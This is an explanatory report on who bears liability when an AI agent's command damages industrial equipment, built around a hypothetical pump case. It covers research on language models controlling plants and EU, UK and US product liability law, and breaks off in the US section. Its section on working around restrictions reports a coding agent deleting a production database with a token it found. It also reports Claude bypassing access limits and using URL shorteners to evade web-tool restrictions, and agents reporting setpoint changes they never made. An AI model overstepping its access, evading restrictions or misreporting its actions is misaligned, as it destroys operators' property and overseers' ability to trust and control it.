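# Who bears responsibility when an AI agent's command physically damages industrial equipment

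## What happens when an AI agent commands a machine, and who is involved?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Most agents work on documents, code or web pages, but some have tools that control industrial equipment and can start a motor, raise the temperature of a furnace or open a valve. A wrong command can destroy the machine without injuring anyone. Somebody then has to bear the cost of the repair and the lost production, and no single rule in the EU, the UK or the US determines who. The answer depends on product liability, contracts, insurance policies and the duty of care owed by the company running the plant. Safety certificates also matter, because companies tend to cite them when something breaks.

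The use of AI agents to control industrial machines is at an early stage. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting a language model to a deployed spray-coating machine for cable bundles. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that ran a whole small factory, but only in simulation. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scores 324 robot-control models against 149 criteria of industrial readiness and finds that even the best models meet only a fraction of them.

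### An invented case: the pump

A hypothetical case makes the legal rules easier to compare. An agent at a process plant has permission to adjust pump speeds, and it raises one pump to 90 percent speed. The discharge valve on the pump's outlet is closed for maintenance, but the agent never received the valve's state. Nothing in the control system blocks the command, and the pump overheats and fails. The failure damages the neighbouring motor and pipework but injures nobody. The pump costs 180,000 euros, the motor and pipework cost 70,000 euros, and the plant loses 900,000 euros of production, for a total of 1.15 million euros.

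When a pump runs with its discharge valve closed, the impeller keeps adding energy to the liquid trapped in the casing and can boil it, as the trade magazine Pumps & Systems explains. The heat required is the liquid's specific heat times its mass times the rise in temperature (Q = cmΔT). For example, heating 50 kilograms of water from 20 to 100 °C takes about 17 megajoules, which a pump putting 50 kilowatts into the water would supply in under six minutes. MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, has warned of pumps exploding after a closed valve or a blockage cut off the flow.

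The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) tells workers who start a pump from a control room to make sure it is ready, and to go and check it or send somebody if they are unsure. An AI agent cannot go and check, so it has only the data that its tools and prompt supply.

### From the tool call to the pump

The model produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into a command for the machine. For Hofmann's spray-coating machine, for example, the model's standing instructions listed the machine's variables, each with a name, an address and a data type. The model also had tools, small programs that read a variable, overwrite it or adjust it by some amount. When a worker asked for the process to start with 20 percent more speed, the model returned two tool calls. One increased the speed variable by 20 percent, and the other wrote "Apply Coating" into a variable reserved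 for actions.

The tool programs then connected to the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that directly drives it. They used OPC UA, a communication standard that lets software read and write values on equipment from different makers. The PLC matched the words to a stored sequence and sent a job number to the robot's controller, and the robot moved. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement as typical of industrial automation, with PLCs collecting the data and exposing the controls, and OPC UA above them as the common interface.

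For the pump, the agent calls its write tool with the speed variable and the value 90. OPC UA carries the value to the PLC, where it becomes a setpoint, a target value for the controller to reach. The PLC passes the setpoint to the drive, the power electronics that feed the motor. The motor speeds up and the impeller turns faster against a shut valve. Each product in this sequence worked as its designers intended, so it will be hard to call any one of them defective.

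Other designs give the agent more information. In the factory that Köhle and colleagues simulated, one software component gave the model a live snapshot of the factory before every decision. Another removed tools that made no sense in the current state, so an agent could not start an inspection before a workpiece had arrived. Engineers choose what an agent can see, and an integrator could have built the pump's agent this way, with the valve position in the snapshot and the speed tool removed while the valve was shut.

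Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe plant equipment in levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies placed AI on these levels in their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Equipment | Part in a case like the pump's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models usually work here, often on exported plant data |
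| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and data archives | Past readings and production plans |
| 2 | Supervisory software and control-room screens | A worker would normally enter the pump speed here |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | The 90 percent setpoint arrives here, and interlocks in controller logic run here |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, drives, motors | The motor speeds up against the shut valve |

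An agent with a write tool spans several of these levels. Its model may run in a data centre, and its command takes effect at level 1.

The nearest barrier is an interlock, a rule in hardware or controller logic that blocks an action when the machine is in a dangerous state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give an example based on the control program of a filling station, where setting the pump to 90 percent is acceptable at a fill weight of 500 grams but not at 3,850 grams. The command is worded the same way in both cases, so a model that receives only the words cannot tell them apart. Their tests on four models support this. They also note that Hofmann's design has no safety check between the model and the controller, though Hofmann and colleagues say an engineer could add safety levels or human approval.

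An interlock for the hypothetical pump would compare the requested speed with the valve's position, so the valve would need a position sensor. A hand-operated maintenance valve may not have one. The plant then has to rely on indirect signs, such as the motor drawing unusually little power, to tell when to stop the pump.

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, according to the 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems from NIST, the US standards institute. Plants traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a fault there could not disable it, although some newer products combine the two. Where they are separate, an agent that writes to the PLC cannot reach the safety system, which can still trip the pump. But engineers design the safety system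 around dangerous events they identified beforehand, so it has no trip for a pump running against a shut valve if nobody listed that event.

### What the agent has authority to do

The law treats agents differently according to their job in the plant, and four jobs matter.

Sometimes an agent only gives advice. Emerson says its Ovation agents help control-room workers resolve problems faster (*Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, Automation World, 2026). A person then decides whether to act on the advice, and a court will look closely at what that person did. But this focus on the person can be excessive. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the "liability sink", in which the nearest human carries the liability because that human is the easiest to sue, even where worse failures happened earlier, in design or deployment.

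The pump's agent did more than advise, since it changed a setpoint. The PLC's program stayed as it was and its limits still applied, but no worker had to approve the new value. CISA urges caution here because problems can escalate before workers notice them. The legal questions move away from the control room, towards whoever gave the agent its authority and decided how far it could push the pump. (Some of the robot models that Kube and colleagues surveyed go further and generate motor commands directly, which leaves less conventional control logic in the way.)

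Rewriting the controller's logic is a bigger step than changing a setpoint, because the interlocks may be part of that logic. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that the two companies showed an agent that writes PLC code in December 2026, though nothing in the demonstration indicated that the code goes automatically to a live controller. As a mechanical defence, NIST advises plants to keep a PLC's key switch in the "Run" position except during programming. In law, new logic can count as a change to the machine, while a new setpoint is a way of using it. A change that creates or raises risk enough is a substantial modification, and whoever made it may be held responsible as a manufacturer.

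Last, an agent could perform a safety function, which is an action that reduces a specific risk, such as stopping the pump at high temperature. Standards and machinery law are strictest for these functions. IEC 61508 grades each one by how reliably it must work. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

### The parties

Five parties can be involved in the dispute over the pump. The model developer trained and supplied the AI model inside the agent. The integrator connected the agent to the plant's control system and configured what it may do. The machine manufacturer designed the pump and placed it on the market. The plant operator runs the plant and employs the control-room workers. The insurer has agreed to cover some of the losses of one or more of the other parties. *AI-Driven Decision-Making May Expose Organizations to Significant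 Liability Risk* (Temple, 2019), written by a US litigator, gives a similar list that includes hardware makers, software providers, sellers, installers and facility owners, but no insurer.

The agent is not a party. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. An agent therefore cannot owe a duty or pay a debt.

In real projects, one company may fill more than one role on the list. A plant operator whose own staff connect the agent is also the integrator, and so is a pump maker that ships an agent with its pumps. CISA tells plants to define these roles with their suppliers in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

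The plant operator is the claimant because it owns the damaged equipment, but it is also an obvious candidate for blame because it let the agent run while a valve was shut. It bears the loss of 1.15 million euros unless it can shift that loss to someone else.

### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about who is responsible for the damage to the pump may mean different things by "responsible", but they usually mean who must compensate the plant operator. One basis for compensation is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as England and the US, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault.

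Breach of a regulatory duty is a matter between a company and the state. Porter and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment before deployment. This procedure shows that a product meets the legal requirements. A company can breach such a duty without damaging anything, and if it pays a fine, the money does not go towards replacing damaged equipment.

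Contractual risk is the risk that a company has agreed to carry. Contract duties bind the parties to the contract and, with rare exceptions, benefit nobody else. The plant operator may therefore have a good contract claim against its integrator but none against a model developer it never dealt with. An insurer's obligation is also contractual, so it can owe payment for damage it did not cause.

Engineering accountability concerns who had the job of getting something right, and an engineer can be accountable in this sense without paying for any damage. For example, somebody should have had the job of supplying valve positions to the pump's agent. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, uses a list of ways such assignments fail: nobody holds the task, more than one party holds it, or nobody communicated it.

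Porter and colleagues divide responsibility into causal, role-based, legal and moral kinds. They suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's command, the shut valve, the missing valve data and the missing interlock all pass this test. The test identifies candidates for responsibility, but choosing among them takes a legal rule or a contract.

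### Why the absence of injury matters

Most safety and product law is meant to protect people, such as workers beside a machine or consumers with a faulty appliance. Engineers have similar priorities. NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and it distinguishes safety systems, whose failure can endanger life, from equipment protection systems, whose failure endangers costly machines. Damage to equipment still counts as a safety matter under CISA's definition, which covers harm to property as well as to people.

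No worker was injured in the pump case, so the dispute is between businesses. Their contracts and insurance policies matter much more than they would if a worker had been injured, because an injured worker has rights that companies cannot easily bargain away among themselves. The kind of loss also matters. The pump counts as damage to the machine that failed, and the motor and pipework count as damage to other property. Lost production is over three quarters of the total, and some or all of it may be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not flow from injury or from damage to the claimant's other property. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for pure economic loss outside a contract.

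The consequences depend partly on luck. AIChE (2013) warns that an exploding pump can severely injure people nearby if it holds a toxic or corrosive liquid. If a maintenance worker had been next to the shut valve, the same command with the same missing data could have led to a personal injury claim and perhaps a prosecution. A regulator could still act if the pump room was empty, since a company can breach a safety duty by exposing people to a risk that never materialises.

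## How do an agent's commands cause damage, and what do tests and incidents show?

In the pump case, the agent sent a speed that would have been fine on most days, but the pump failed because the agent had no reading from the discharge valve. Besides lacking data on a machine's state, an agent can cause damage by getting a number wrong, sending a sensible command at a bad moment, wearing a machine out by running it hard for months, or getting round a restriction to finish its task. It matters which of these happened because different companies are in a position to prevent them.

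### Missing machine state

In November 2026, Taukoor and colleagues at Singapore Management University published a test of whether language models can judge a command without seeing the state of the machine. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for three systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair used the same command, but with the machine in different states, so the right answer was "allow" in one case and "deny" in the other. One pair used the filling-station command to set the pump to 90 percent, at two different fill weights. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

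No model, however good, can do this reliably from the command alone. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer to command c in state s, and suppose σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂) for two states s₁ and s₂. A model that receives only the command computes some function f(c), so it gives the same answer in both states and is wrong in at least one. Guessing doesn't help. If the model gives the right answer for s₁ with probability q, it gives the right answer for s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2. The chance of getting both right on independent tries is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4.

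The team then tried four open models. Each received the command alone, then with the equipment's rules, and then with both the rules and the current state values. The researchers asked every question five times and scored the most common answer.

| | Correct pairs out of 15: command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
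| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Rule evaluator | not applicable | not applicable | 15 |

Without the state values, Llama and Qwen occasionally got a pair right, but only because their answers to identical prompts varied between calls. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything. Since 33 of the 50 individual test cases were unsafe, Mistral Small was right 66 percent of the time and Mistral 7B 34 percent. A plant operator comparing their accuracy would have had no good reason to prefer Mistral Small, because neither model distinguished between the two cases in any pair.

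The rule evaluator in the last row is an ordinary program that applies the equipment's rules to the state values. Its perfect score confirms that the rules and state values together held enough information to determine the correct answers, but it isn't independent evidence of safety, because the same rules produced the answer key.

The test has limits. The researchers wrote the commands themselves, chose the states and made up the rules for two of the three systems; the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. The state values were clean, complete and current, which a plant's data often isn't. No command ran on real or simulated equipment. The models were also small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so their scores of 0 to 13 are weak evidence of what a leading model would do with the same values, though the proof applies to leading models too.

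A better model could not have worked out from the pump command that 90 percent was dangerous. At most, it could have noticed the gap in its information and asked somebody to check the valve, but the test didn't offer that option. The integrator decided what the agent could see, which is a good reason to consider the integrator's responsibility before the model developer's.

Supplying the data may not be enough, because how an engineer presents it also matters. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, put reasoning models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. In one scenario, the plant had to change its product grade. Claude Sonnet-5 received a summary that listed the target and measured values side by side, and it did nothing in all three runs. When Alhazmi added the difference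 between the two values, the model corrected the grade every time.

### Wrong signs, units and ranges

An agent can have all the information it needs and still send the wrong number. Before Hofmann and colleagues connected a model to their spray-coating machine, they tried the method on a demonstrator, a Siemens PLC with four parameters. They gave each of five models 50 commands. The three GPT-5 models carried out 96 to 98 percent correctly, and the two open-weight models carried out 90 percent correctly.

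The individual errors are more worrying than the percentages. Most were sign errors. For example, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. Another model ran its tools twice and added 40 to the speed instead of 20. A third read "drop motorspeed 5" as an instruction to set the speed to 5. At 98 percent accuracy, a plant that sent 100 commands a day would average two errors a day.

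With no safety check before the PLC, a command with a reversed sign would reach it on the spray-coating machine, and only the PLC's own logic could stop it. The machine stores a minimum and maximum for each parameter, which the model can read, but this is weaker protection than having the PLC enforce them. The deployed machine also used a different model from the five tested and received its input through speech recognition, so the demonstrator's accuracy may not carry over.

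Units cause similar trouble because PLCs often store measurements as bare integers. The number 90 could mean 90 percent, 9.0 bar or 90 revolutions per minute, depending on the scale an engineer chose. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested four open-weight models on records from a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. The models performed nine tasks, such as interpreting a reading or diagnosing a past fault, and were scored on how often they avoided the most tempting mistake. With only addresses and raw integers, they avoided it in about 6 percent of trials. Adding names, units and quality flags raised that to about 60 percent, and also adding a written description of the plant raised it to 80 percent. The tasks didn't involve sending commands, but an agent that misreads a value is likely to send a bad one.

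Commands outside a machine's permitted range are the easiest to stop. Taukoor and colleagues gave Mistral 7B 35 such commands. The model rejected 8 when it had only the wording and 32 when it also had the permitted ranges. A fixed limit in the PLC would have rejected all 35. But a range limit would have allowed the command to the hypothetical pump, because that pump can run normally at 90 percent when its valve is open.

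### The right command at the wrong time

Some commands that are usually sensible cause harm because of what else is happening at the time. The clearest examples come from *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which used a simulated plant with a reactor, a distillation column, five pairs of pumps and eleven automatic safety functions that the agent could not bypass. The study ran the plant through 20 fault scenarios, including failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling.

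On the whole, the agents helped. Without one, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With a small model, GPT-5 nano, the plant stopped in 5 to 11, depending on how often the model could act and how the researchers checked its proposals. Many of the fixes were simple, such as starting the standby pump when the main one failed.

One failure resembles the pump case. A drum was leaking, and the agent lowered its level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes if the agent had done nothing. In another scenario, the agent repeatedly cut production and adjusted pressure. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant tripped after the original fault had gone. The researchers also gave the models operating manuals and more process information in a few failed scenarios, but this did not consistently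 help. In several trials, the models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, although the prompt included its level.

Alhazmi's results are more favourable, perhaps because the models were stronger. With basic control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes, while Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, kept it within limits in all 39. Across four configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In one of them, the model GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its adjustments drained a vessel until the plant shut down. An automatic checker had approved every step because it assessed each action separately and did not detect that the sequence was leading to a shutdown. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that called for no action, without causing harm in 41 of them.

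A plant does not need an agent to get these benefits. The plant's conventional advanced control also kept all 39 episodes within limits, and so did a simple table of rules, although the table was much worse at identifying the fault. The agent did better than basic control, but that is a weak comparison for a plant that could afford something better.

A trip in these simulations is a protective stop, so the results mainly show lost production. Whether a machine breaks depends on whether it has a suitable trip, and the hypothetical pump had none.

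Timing is also harder in a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated plant while the model worked, and average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to almost seven minutes, depending on the model and the method of checking. Alhazmi allowed a fixed delay of three minutes. The water in the hypothetical pump could boil in under six minutes, so a slow agent might recognise the problem but send the stop command too late. A valve can also close after software checks it but before the command takes effect, and Taukoor and colleagues say a deployed system has to guard against this.

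### Slow wear

An agent trying to raise output or save energy may hold a machine close to its limits for months. No single command is wrong, but the parts wear out early. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, for example, life falls with the cube of the load, so 20 percent more load shortens a bearing's life by about 42 percent.

There is much less evidence for this route than for the others. The closest is *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which covers production lines that process material from one roll to another. A language model suggests changes to the controller, and a filter tests each one in simulation before it reaches the hardware. The filter limits how quickly the control signal can change, because aggressive settings from the model could cause abrupt changes in torque and damage the actuators. This is a precaution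 and doesn't show that any actuator failed.

Alhazmi's experiment gives some reason to doubt that models push machines hard by default. Sonnet-5 ran the reactant feed about 19 percent below the level used by the plant's conventional advanced controller and stayed slightly further from the pressure limit, giving up production for safety. But Alhazmi attributes this balance to the operating procedure in the prompt, so an agent told to favour output might put production ahead of safety. The episodes also lasted only 48 simulated hours, far too short for wear to show.

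Gradual wear would make a difficult case for the plant operator. The pump failed minutes after a logged command, but a bearing wears out over thousands of acceptable commands, with no obvious moment when anything went wrong.

### Working around a restriction

The best-known examples of agents getting past restrictions come from software. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. The deletion took a single call to the cloud provider and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

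The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it never exceeded the access the token allowed. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company's founder put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. The provider let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation.

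Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour during the company's own testing and everyday use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

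Neither case involved a machine, and a plant has physical protections that a database lacks, but both cases show how little a written instruction guarantees. Suppose the pump agent's prompt had said to stay below 80 percent during maintenance, while its credential allowed it to write any speed. The agent could still have written a higher speed, so the damage it could do would depend on the credential, not the prompt. The integrator usually sets up the credential, and the plant operator usually approves it.

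Joo and Kim's trial is the most useful for this question because it tested agents on live equipment. In 14 runs at the Korean air-handling plant, agents could change setpoints to meet goals such as raising the temperature of a test chamber by 0.6 °C. The agent could change only one setpoint per run, and every command had to pass through a fixed safety layer that checked the setpoint, its range, and the size and frequency of changes. The agents reached the target in 12 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands they sent.

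Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was off limits. The researchers hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could use, so the agents had to learn it from the refusals, which shouldn't be read as signs of defiance. Eleven of the fifteen concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the supply air. Another nine commands exceeded a limit on the total change, and in one run the agent kept asking for more until five refusals in a row ended the run. On a plant without a layer to refuse them, these commands would have gone to the controller.

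In at least four of the same runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made, a problem that a safety layer can't fix. In one run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. Both times it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. A control-room worker who read a false report that the pump had slowed down might well leave it running against the shut valve.

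### Robots and the record of physical damage

Models that control robots directly are less ready for factory use. In the survey by Kube and colleagues, Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest of the 324 models but met only about 12 percent of the criteria. Only 3.4 percent of the models met any of the criteria on safety and compliance, and only one met the criterion on reacting to hazards in real time. The researchers used a language model to rate each robot model from its published paper, and they checked this method against expert judgement. They counted a criterion as met only if the paper supported it, so a robot may be safer than its score suggests. Still, a company that installs one of these models has little published safety evidence to rely on if the robot later wrecks a spindle.

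None of the trials and software incidents above involved an AI agent physically destroying industrial equipment. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) opens with an accident it presents as real, in which a robot arm at a German car plant misjudged the orientation of a component in 2024 and injured a worker. Six parties, from the robot's maker to the insurer, all denied liability. The abstract names no plant, court or accident report, so the story can illustrate how such a dispute might go but can't count as a documented case. It also concerns an injury, which is more likely to leave a public record than a broken pump. A plant operator that loses a machine when nobody is hurt may have little reason to tell anyone except its insurer and suppliers.

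## Does product liability law cover damaged industrial equipment?

Product liability law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but in the EU and the UK the strict rules cover harm to people and their private belongings, not a company's broken pump. US law lets businesses claim for damaged equipment, but usually not for damage to the defective product itself. The plant operator can also sue for negligence, where the amount it can claim can depend on whether it blames the pump or the agent.

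### The EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out the EU's new product liability rules and replaces a directive from 1985. Its definition of a product looks promising for the plant operator, because Article 4 covers any movable item and expressly includes software. Under the recitals, the paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The pump's agent is therefore a product, even if its model runs in a data centre and the plant pays for it by subscription.

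Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. An integrator that builds a commercial agent on an exempt model can be liable for the model's defects, but the people who released the model can't be.

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component went into the product within the product manufacturer's control and made it defective. Control includes consenting to a connection that somebody else makes, but according to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A pump maker therefore takes responsibility for an agent it ships with its pumps, but it doesn't take responsibility for every agent that sends OPC UA commands just because its drive accepts them.

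The plant operator's claim fails under Article 5, which gives only human beings ("natural persons") a right to compensation. Insurers and others can take over an injured person's claim, but a company has no claim of its own.

Even without Article 5, the claim would fail at Article 6, which lists the kinds of damage that count. Damage to property counts, with three exceptions:

- the defective product itself
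- a product damaged by a defective component that its manufacturer built in or allowed in
- property used exclusively for professional purposes

The third exception rules out compensation for the pump, the motor and the pipework, whichever product was defective. Lost production isn't covered either, because the directive compensates financial losses only when they result from a listed kind of damage. The plant operator therefore can't recover any of its 1.15 million euros under the directive.

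A few equipment owners can still claim. Suppose a farmer, trading as an individual, owns a pump that supplies both the dairy and the family kitchen. The farmer is a natural person and the pump isn't used exclusively for work, so the farmer could bring a strict liability claim if a defective agent wrecked it. Equipment in industrial plants rarely meets both conditions.

National law can extend strict liability to business property. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer v Dalkia France* (2009), a generator at a hospital in Lyon caught fire after its alternator overheated. The EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not stop France from applying strict liability to professional property, because the directive did not regulate that kind of damage. Article 1245-1 of the French Civil Code covers property other than the defective product and makes no exception for business use, so a French plant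 could have a strict liability claim if a defect in the pump damaged its motor and pipework.

This option should survive under the new directive because the 2009 reasoning should still hold, though no court has yet had to decide. The new directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules than its own, but so did the old one on the matters it covered, and Article 6 of the new directive does not affect other national liability regimes.

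### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products from after 9 December, and the old directive covered only those from before that date, so neither covered products from 9 December itself. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published in May, closed this gap.

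One accident can involve both directives, because a pump installed in 2019 stays under the old one while an agent bought in 2027 comes under the new one. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new directive. Which directive applies makes little difference for the plant operator's own losses, since the 1985 directive also covered only property meant for private use and mainly used that way.

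Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and several will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament has since passed its act, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new act in November, but with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

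If a state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts must then still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### If the pump had injured someone

If a maintenance worker beside the pump had been burned, the directive would apply in full to the worker's claim, because the worker is a natural person and Article 6 lists personal injury. The directive would also cover the worker's phone if it broke, but not the 180,000-euro pump.

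The worker would need to show that a product was defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so the court wouldn't ask what this worker happened to believe. It would consider all the circumstances, and several of them matter for an AI agent:

- reasonably foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration by people working with machinery
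- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to this one
- any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale
- mandatory safety requirements
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so

The argument that the model itself was defective is weak, because nobody gave it a reading from the valve. It is easier to argue that the agent was defective as the integrator configured it, because a closed valve during maintenance is easy to foresee. A manual instruction to check the valves might not protect the integrator from liability, since, according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

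According to a recital in the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This plainly covers an agent that adapts to the plant over time. Many models don't learn after release but can still return different commands for the same input, which isn't learning in the directive's sense. But the same recital refers to a legitimate expectation that software and its algorithms prevent hazardous behaviour, and it would be odd if a manufacturer could escape that expectation because its product was erratic from the start.

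Updates extend a manufacturer's responsibility. Article 11 normally gives a manufacturer a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence doesn't apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control. If the integrator tests the agent in March and the model developer replaces the hosted model in June with a version that sometimes reverses a sign, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the March version didn't have the defect.

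The model developer has another defense. A component manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is due to the design of the larger product. In the pump case, the developer would argue that the integrator decided what the agent could see and change, which is a good argument on these facts.

Article 11 also contains a state-of-the-art defence, or development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the manufacturer still controls the product after sale, knowledge that emerges during that period can count against the manufacturer.

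A 1995 German case suggests that the maker of an AI agent could not use this defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted one particular bad command. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded because of a fine crack. The bottler argued that it could not have found the crack, but the court refused the defence because the industry knew that reused bottles could crack, even if no inspection could catch every one. Similarly, AI developers can't list every error in advance, but they know that their models make errors. The proof by Taukoor and colleagues that a model can't judge some commands without knowing the machine's state makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance of that danger.

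Member states can exclude or limit the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

The worker would have other advantages that the plant operator lacks. The directive eases the burden of proof in difficult technical cases, and when several manufacturers are liable, each can owe the whole sum. Negligence by the plant operator wouldn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the worker, and no contract could limit that liability.

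The plant operator could even be a defendant. Under Article 8, a company that substantially modifies a machine outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as the machine's manufacturer. Connecting an agent to a pump might be a substantial modification if it changes the pump's performance in a way the pump maker did not foresee and increases the danger.

A plant that builds its own agent can also be liable as a manufacturer. Article 4 treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and the first commercial use of that product puts it into service. Januschewsky's view that a business doesn't become a manufacturer just by using AI internally is right for a plant that buys a finished agent and uses it as supplied.

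### The UK

Great Britain still uses the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which implemented the old EU directive. Section 5 excludes damage to the defective product. It also excludes damage to other property unless that property is of a kind ordinarily intended for private use and the claimant mainly intended it for private use. Industrial pumps meet neither condition. Unlike the new EU directive, the Act doesn't limit claims to natural persons, but the property rule still prevents businesses from claiming for damaged industrial equipment.

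It is also unclear whether the agent is a product at all. The Act covers goods and electricity, and Parliament passed it when software usually came on a disk. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), strict liability typically applies only where AI is embedded in a tangible product. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, gives robots and automated machines as examples. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that pure software and AI supplied as a service are unlikely to be goods.

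So an agent built into the pump's controller would probably count, while one that sends commands from the cloud probably wouldn't. The statement doesn't bind any court, and the Law Commission is reviewing the law. But product liability law wouldn't cover the broken pump whether or not the agent counts.

Northern Ireland has its own legislation from 1987 and must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026). A worker injured in Belfast may therefore be able to treat a cloud agent as a product, while a worker injured in Birmingham cannot. A plant operator in either city would still have no strict liability claim for damage to its equipment.

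### The United States

American product liability law is mostly state law and has no general exclusion for business property. The economic loss rule limits it instead, by leaving claims about a disappointing product to contract law.

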